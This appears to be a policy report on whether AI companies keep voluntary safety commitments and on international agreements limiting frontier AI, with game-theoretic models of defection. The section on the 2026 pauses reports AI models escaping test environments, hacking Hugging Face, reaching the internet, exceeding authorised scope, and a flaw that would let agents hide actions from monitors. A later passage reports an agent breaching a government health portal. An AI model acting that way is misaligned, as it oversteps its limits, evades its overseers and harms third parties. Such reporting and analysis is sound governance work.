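OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and the average for all 16 companies was 53.3 per cent. The results fit the argument of Downs and colleagues that parties mostly keep commitments that require little change in their behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was about 17 per cent. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or images got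 credit automatically.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The firms competing hardest at the frontier therefore had the best record on paper. The promises were less relevant to some of the others, since companies that mostly don't develop models have few weights to protect.

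A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. It could protect its model weights well without saying so, since only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. No comparable scores exist from before 2023, so nobody can tell how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, or whether one company's poor record led others to relax.

The best record of the Seoul commitments is a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with frameworks, though xAI had published only a draft. Several signatories, including 01.AI and Inflection, had published nothing. A year later, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The two counts may use slightly different criteria, but evidently few of the late signatories published a framework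 during that year.

Companies also reported on themselves. For the French summit, OpenAI (2025) described a new board committee with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee may well be useful, but outsiders couldn't see how it would act when it had to decide on a release.

### Late reports at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

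xAI, Elon Musk's company, had promised to replace its draft framework within three months. It took about six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then one of the strongest models available, also without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, answered that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August, along with the final framework.

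OpenAI also lapsed in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said none was necessary because the model wasn't at the frontier.

Google and OpenAI disputed only whether the duty to publish a safety report covered a particular release, and xAI's adviser defended the company's testing. No company argued that the reports were pointless. Under Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction, these were disputes over application, and the protests from rival researchers suggest that people in the industry still saw a missing report as a violation. But a report published weeks after a release can't help anyone decide whether the release is safe, and a company can call almost any model experimental to justify not publishing one.

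The companies also faced few consequences for the lapses. Less than a week after xAI released Grok 4, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Three leading developers had released models without reports within about four months, which weakly suggests that some were copying others. But they were all racing to release new models, which could also explain the timing.

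### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

It is normally hard to know in advance how many others must defect before a party stops complying, but OpenAI came close to publishing its own threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", so one defector could be enough to change OpenAI's commitments.

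OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which is understandable because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

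The clause resembles the rule in the Vienna Convention that lets a specially affected party suspend a treaty between itself and the offender. But a state can suspend a tariff cut for the offender alone, while a company that weakens its safeguards puts everyone at risk and hardly hurts its rival. The clause therefore looks more like limited permission to follow a defector than enforcement. No public use of it is known, and the second condition should make any use visible.

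### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set required protections for each level of model capability. It committed the company to stop training or deployment if its models became too dangerous for the protections it had in place, until it had the required ones. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment.

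In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a lesson from more than two years of using the policy. According to Firstpost, it told reporters that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The Edge Singapore quotes Anthropic's complaint that policy had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", and reports that the company would no longer delay dangerous development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, describe the argument as a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

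Anthropic may have removed its pledge in response to defection or just to competition. Its stated reasons concern the whole industry and the government. If it had been reacting to a defection, it would probably have pointed to a rival's broken promise. The policy also had a clause for a defecting rival. In the first version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for catastrophe. The second version widened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could have invoked this clause instead of removing the pledge.

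Some of the other reasons had little to do with rivals. Reaching a threshold would have triggered very expensive protections, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit reaching one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also claimed that the highest security standards aren't currently possible for anyone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he noted that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, although readers could easily have thought it had bound itself.

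Competition in general therefore explains the change better than any single defection. Anthropic's complaint about regulation still gives some support to the case for punishment, because the company was more or less saying that it wouldn't hold back while nothing stopped others from going ahead. In the repeated game, a low q discourages restraint in the same way, even if nobody has cheated yet.

The new policy also changed Anthropic's starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future protections and would lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point can affect the outcome even when companies' preferences are the same. Suppose five companies each want an expensive safeguard only if the other four have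 it too. They will all keep the safeguard if they all start with it, but none will adopt it if they all start without it and wait for the others.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable, and to report regularly on its models' risks. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

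Anthropic's policy change is closer to a lawful exit than to a breach, because the company announced it and had never promised to keep the policy unchanged. But if Anthropic released a model whose risk exceeded its own limits because competitors were about to do the same, it would break the Seoul promise it made to two governments in 2024. By the summer, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

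### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026), five months after Anthropic said that pausing alone made little sense. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued.

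OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules and insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its secure environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

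After the pause, it was still unclear whether the fixes were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

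In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible, but they are weaker evidence that companies keep promises. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has good reasons to prevent more break-ins even if it has made no commitment, including lawsuits and the risk that the agents will break into its own systems. Both training pauses were also short. Anthropic's argument was about a pause that might last until someone solved a hard technical problem, and an 11-day delay is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a pause that long.

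### Promises to let outsiders in

The Hugging Face attack also led several AI companies to make similar promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed these posts, and others by the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One company's pledge seems to have encouraged the next. But posting a promise takes almost no effort, and the companies differed when they had to carry it out.

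| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Staff from four organisations |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Some internal models, training processes and employees |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
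| Publication | Anthropic may require narrow redactions, and METR may question them publicly | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to know almost as much about its systems as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports, however, that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that both choose their own reviewers. It adds that only METR has full access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish.

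OpenAI's version was narrower. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

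OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, with more than 100 signatories, had proposed minimum conditions two months earlier, and METR had published its own proposals in October.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI was admitting credible groups at all, since nobody had forced it to, but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI has lost some trust over this but has faced no visible penalty. If Anthropic now narrowed METR's access and cited OpenAI's terms, that would be a fairly clear case of erosion. So far, there is firmer evidence that the promise spread quickly and that one company then kept it better than another.

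### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

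According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January too. These terms improve on the 2023 commitments, which had neither deadlines nor outside auditors, though each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

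A modest shared standard can also make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise of its own, much as Brewster argued about treaty remedies. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, and he noticed that the company cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

### Where law has taken over

Some of these promises are now legal duties. Williams and Freund report that company frameworks became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act. California's law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models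 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion by February 2026, so the company could treat a $1 million penalty as a business expense. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover might deter it. No frontier developer is yet known to have been fined under any of these laws.

Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks give them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a separate document to meet its statutory duties, which may keep courts from enforcing its more ambitious voluntary goals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise sets out formal procedures for assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents to outside bodies.

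The most immediate threat of a penalty comes from an older law against unfair or deceptive practices. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether several leading AI companies have broken it, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will demand documents and testimony from executives. A company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have could be liable for deceiving the public, even though it didn't have to promise the safeguard. That would be a penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, but companies that had made no commitment wouldn't face it.

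## Frontier AI development outside an agreement

At the start of December 2026, no agreement between states limited frontier AI development, so any estimate of the likely effects of defection has to rely on proposals, formal models and older treaties. A government can fine a company that breaks a safety promise, but no authority could fine the United States or China for building dangerous AI.

### What governments have agreed

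The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, mentions the channel and discussions of risks and benefits, but no limit on what either country may build.

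Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even then, the channel would mostly carry news of accidents that had already happened.

On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December,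 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would restrict how armies use AI, not how capable it can be. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips that same week. The restriction hurts China, but it isn't punishment for defection, because China had broken no agreement on AI.

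Wider efforts are at an even earlier stage. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit AI capabilities. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that he wanted the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight.

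### Three ways to be outside

If most countries agreed not to train any AI system above a certain size, a country could still exceed the limit if it never joined, lawfully withdrew, or cheated in secret. A withdrawing country would give the others some warning, but it might already have everything it needed to train a larger system. If a secret project were discovered, other countries would learn that inspectors had missed it, and they might also lose confidence in the remaining parties' compliance.

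The same model is equally dangerous in all three cases, so a proposal that deals only with cheating by members leaves much of the problem unsolved.

### The missile treaty that two powers abandoned

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful precedent for an AI deal between two leading powers. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and they inspected each other's sites until 2001.

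According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The United States made the accusation public only in 2014, and Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. Neither government claimed the ban itself was wrong.

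The United States punished Russia lightly at first. In December 2017 it restricted trade with two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It said Russia could still save the treaty by destroying the missiles, but Russia refused, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

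The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty was partly enforcement, since the United States had offered to stay if Russia complied. But China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced his plan to leave. In 2024 the US army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, where it could threaten Chinese targets.

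The United States had also cited threats from outsiders when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). A two-power agreement can therefore fail even if both powers trust each other, because neither can accept a limit that lets a third country overtake it.

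The INF Treaty survived for more than a decade after the first reported test of the 9M729. One new type of cruise missile didn't decide the balance of power, so the United States had time to investigate, complain and respond. A breakthrough in AI might leave other states much less time to act.

### When the prize is too large

In the repeated game, the probability of later punishment, q, must be at least [(T − R)/(R − P)] × [(1 − δ)/δ] to deter defection. With T = 9 and δ = 0.8, three defections in four had to meet punishment. Now let the prize for defecting alone rise to T = 12, and leave R at 3 and P at 1:

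[(12 − 3)/(3 − 1)] × [(1 − 0.8)/0.8] = 4.5 × 0.25 = 1.125.

A probability can't exceed 1, so a state gains by defecting even if the other state is certain to end cooperation afterwards. The rule therefore has to rely on preventing the defector from getting the prize.

Suppose inspectors discover a share d of attempts early enough for other states to stop them, and a state that is stopped gets 1 that year instead of 12. A state that makes an attempt then gains 9 − 11d on average in the first year and loses 8q, in present value, to later punishment. Deterrence therefore requires d to be at least (9 − 8q)/11.

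| Later punishment | Attempts that others must stop early |
|---|---|
| Certain | 9% |
| Half the time | 45% |
| Never | 82% |
| Never, and a successful defector gets 12 every year | 96% |

In the last row, which describes a permanent lead, a successful attempt is worth 60 in today's terms, a stopped attempt 13 and steady compliance 15. Inspectors can miss many attempts and still deter cheating if states that succeed are usually punished later, but they can miss hardly any if success puts a state beyond punishment.

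These conclusions depend on the chosen numbers. If the state cares more about the future, with δ at 0.95, punishing 24 per cent of defections is enough to deter it even when T is 12. If harsher sanctions cut P from 1 to 0.75, certain punishment is just enough to deter defection at δ = 0.8.

The most disputed assumption is how much a defector would gain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because people and organisations adapt slowly. If they are right, T is modest, and ordinary trade penalties may be enough to deter defection. Leads in AI can also be short. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Such a lead is worth much more if AI can speed up its own development in that time.

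Others doubt that the winner would get a prize. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence, a system much smarter than people at everything, could kill everyone, including the people who built it. If a government sees a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that it values at −100, trying to build such a system is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100, or 0.8. That is less than the 3 it gets by complying, so it would comply without a threat of punishment. The governments likely to defect are those that think the danger is exaggerated or that a rival will go ahead anyway.

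### How the proposals treat outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted the most detailed of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ceiling is low by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

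Non-parties could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The draft commits members to assist such measures, or at least not to impede them. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. Scher and colleagues defend this severity by pointing to the four countries that got nuclear weapons outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They think even one such failure with superintelligence would be too many.

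They also explain why the halt would have to be global. A pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before someone else did.

The main objection is that the draft has strong means of controlling everyone except the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They are the only initial members of its executive council, which decides by consensus and approves challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites). Either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, although each would also use its own intelligence agencies to watch the other. If one left openly, it would lose access to new chips but might keep the ones it had. Scher and colleagues accept that such a country could break out quickly, and that the political will for their plan doesn't exist.

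Finke considers a less hopeful scenario, in which China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement, a few less capable states have not, and nobody can shut down anyone else's data centres. The great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking it, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states still gain from trading with each other once some have advanced AI, which is uncertain.

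He recommends a five-year agreement that could be extended by two years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A party could withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

He bases the four months on the risk that a non-signatory that had been well behind buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories need to be free to resume development before that data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but one developer had completed a frontier facility in about four. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 28 per cent had shorter ones.

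A signatory that wants to win the AI race could exploit the exit meant to protect signatories from an outsider. A great power may already have data centres full of chips that it uses to run existing models. It could prepare during the notice period and start training the day its withdrawal took effect, while the others had four months to persuade it, punish it or join the race. One outsider's progress could therefore turn several compliant states into lawful competitors. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

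Even if the agreement had no withdrawal clause, states might still find a way to leave. Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, the ground on which Ukraine tried to suspend the landmine ban. But that ground covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read his paper would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one.

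*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes enforcing AI standards through trade. An international organisation would certify states whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling them chips. A state would face the same loss whether it had never joined, had left or had lost its certificate for cheating, as with the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with outsiders. If losing trade cut P from 1 to −1, with T at 12 and δ at 0.8, certified states would have to punish 56 per cent of defections to deter them.

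Similar ideas now have some political support. In a message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the call.

Such restrictions would work best against countries that need foreign markets and chips. They seem much less likely to work against the United States. If American regulation failed the test, certified states would have to stop importing American software, and probably most products designed with it. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods an uncertified AI system had helped to make. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue outside it.

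In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states might deter one another without a treaty. They expect any state that appears close to dominating the others through AI to face sabotage, whether or not it belongs to an agreement. Rivals might spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make these threats clear and build data centres away from cities.

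Sabotage at least deals with the large-prize problem, because it happens before anyone has won. But nuclear threats deter an attack that everybody can recognise, whereas AI improves gradually and there is no agreed test for when a project has become intolerable. A government might attack too late, or attack an ordinary commercial training run by mistake. The target could be a nuclear power and might retaliate. In Iran, inspectors lost some of their access because nuclear sites under inspection were bombed, and a threat to bomb data centres could similarly encourage states to hide them.

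| Proposal | Non-party | Party that has left | Party that cheats in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No chips, then sanctions and possible disruption | Treated as a non-party, but may keep its chips | Inspections, then sanctions and possible disruption |
| Finke | Pressure to join; its progress may justify others' withdrawal | Free to develop after four months' notice | Loss of reputation, minor material penalties |
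| Trager and colleagues | Loses trade with certified states | The same | The same, once it loses its certificate |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Sabotage if it nears dominance | The same | The same, if rivals find out |

### Models of an AI race

The Anh Han and colleagues have studied when developers sacrifice safety for speed. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), two developers race towards a prize. A careful developer moves at speed 1, while a careless one moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn more.

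Suppose the prize, B, is close and far larger than any other income. Two careful developers earn B/2 each on average. Two careless ones each earn (1 − p)sB/2 per unit of time, because they finish sooner but may fail. Both therefore earn more if both are careful, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. But when a careless developer competes with a careful one, the careless one wins unless disaster strikes, so it earns (1 − p)sB on average and the careful one earns nothing. Against an even mix of the two types, a careful developer earns more than a careless one only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

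If carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster, s is 1.5 and the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but carelessness tends to spread. Below 33 per cent, speed is the better choice in the model.

In a 2021 paper, Han and colleagues let developers slow down careless rivals by giving up some of their own speed. These sanctions could make the race safer, but they could also suppress innovation where the risk was low. A third paper, in 2022, let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and sanctioned only those who broke their pledge. This voluntary system produced good outcomes in all the short races the paper examined.

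The 2022 result is encouraging for agreements that leave some states outside, but it depends on reliably sanctioning those who break their pledges. The careless developer in these models loses only its own earnings. If a disaster could harm everyone, outsiders would put those who had pledged at risk, and leaving outsiders unsanctioned would be harder to justify. The models also describe many developers who gradually copy each other's successful strategies, whereas two governments may each make a single decision that they can't reverse.

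Openness between rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the risk of disaster rose with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they knew about each other's capabilities. Inspectors may therefore do better to confirm that states are within the limit without revealing who is ahead.

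### Harm without erosion

In most of the earlier cases, one violation did limited damage by itself. A single factory making CFC-11 adds little to the chlorine in the atmosphere, and one country's excessive deficit rarely threatens the whole currency. The greater worry was that other states would start breaking the rules too.

If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an agreement to prevent it could fail completely without any erosion of its norm. Every other member might keep the rule, condemn the violator and pay for more inspectors, and a single defection could still be fatal. Suppose five states are capable of breaking the limit, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one defection within ten years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. A compliance rate of 99 per cent would be excellent for most treaties but too low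 for this one. This risk also explains why the draft agreement tries so hard to keep chips away from non-parties, since fewer capable states means fewer possible defectors.

The harm could be serious even if superintelligence never arrives. A trained model is cheap to copy, so one that a state built in defiance of the limit could reach others through theft or open release. A model's mistakes can also harm states that had no part in training it. For example, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

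### What inspectors could detect

Verifying an AI agreement would reassure states that others were complying and warn them of a defection early enough to stop it. Large training runs are a reasonable target because they need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose tracing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips in monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones.

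Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half its maximum speed, a cluster of that size would take about 15 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which runs need approval, and about four years to reach the main limit of 10^24. A state that hid a small cluster could therefore do some forbidden work, but it would need a much larger one to break the main limit quickly.

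That protection weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run that takes the small cluster four years would take about 18 days with the methods available four years later. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods. This is much harder to verify than the location of chips, because a good idea doesn't require a building or an unusual amount of electricity. But they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview some of them.

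Inspectors also can't stop a state that breaks the rules openly. Finding a forbidden training run helps only if other governments are ready to act before it finishes, and the INF case shows how long they can argue about evidence.

Verification will be harder if governments wait. The draft agreement concentrates on training because it assumes existing models aren't yet dangerous enough to need strict control. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research itself, inspectors would also have to monitor what it does after training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive. This may happen soon. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly able to build its successors, according to Il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*. He proposed a "speed limit" on this process, negotiated with China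 on the model of the SALT agreements, but Trump has rejected slowing down.
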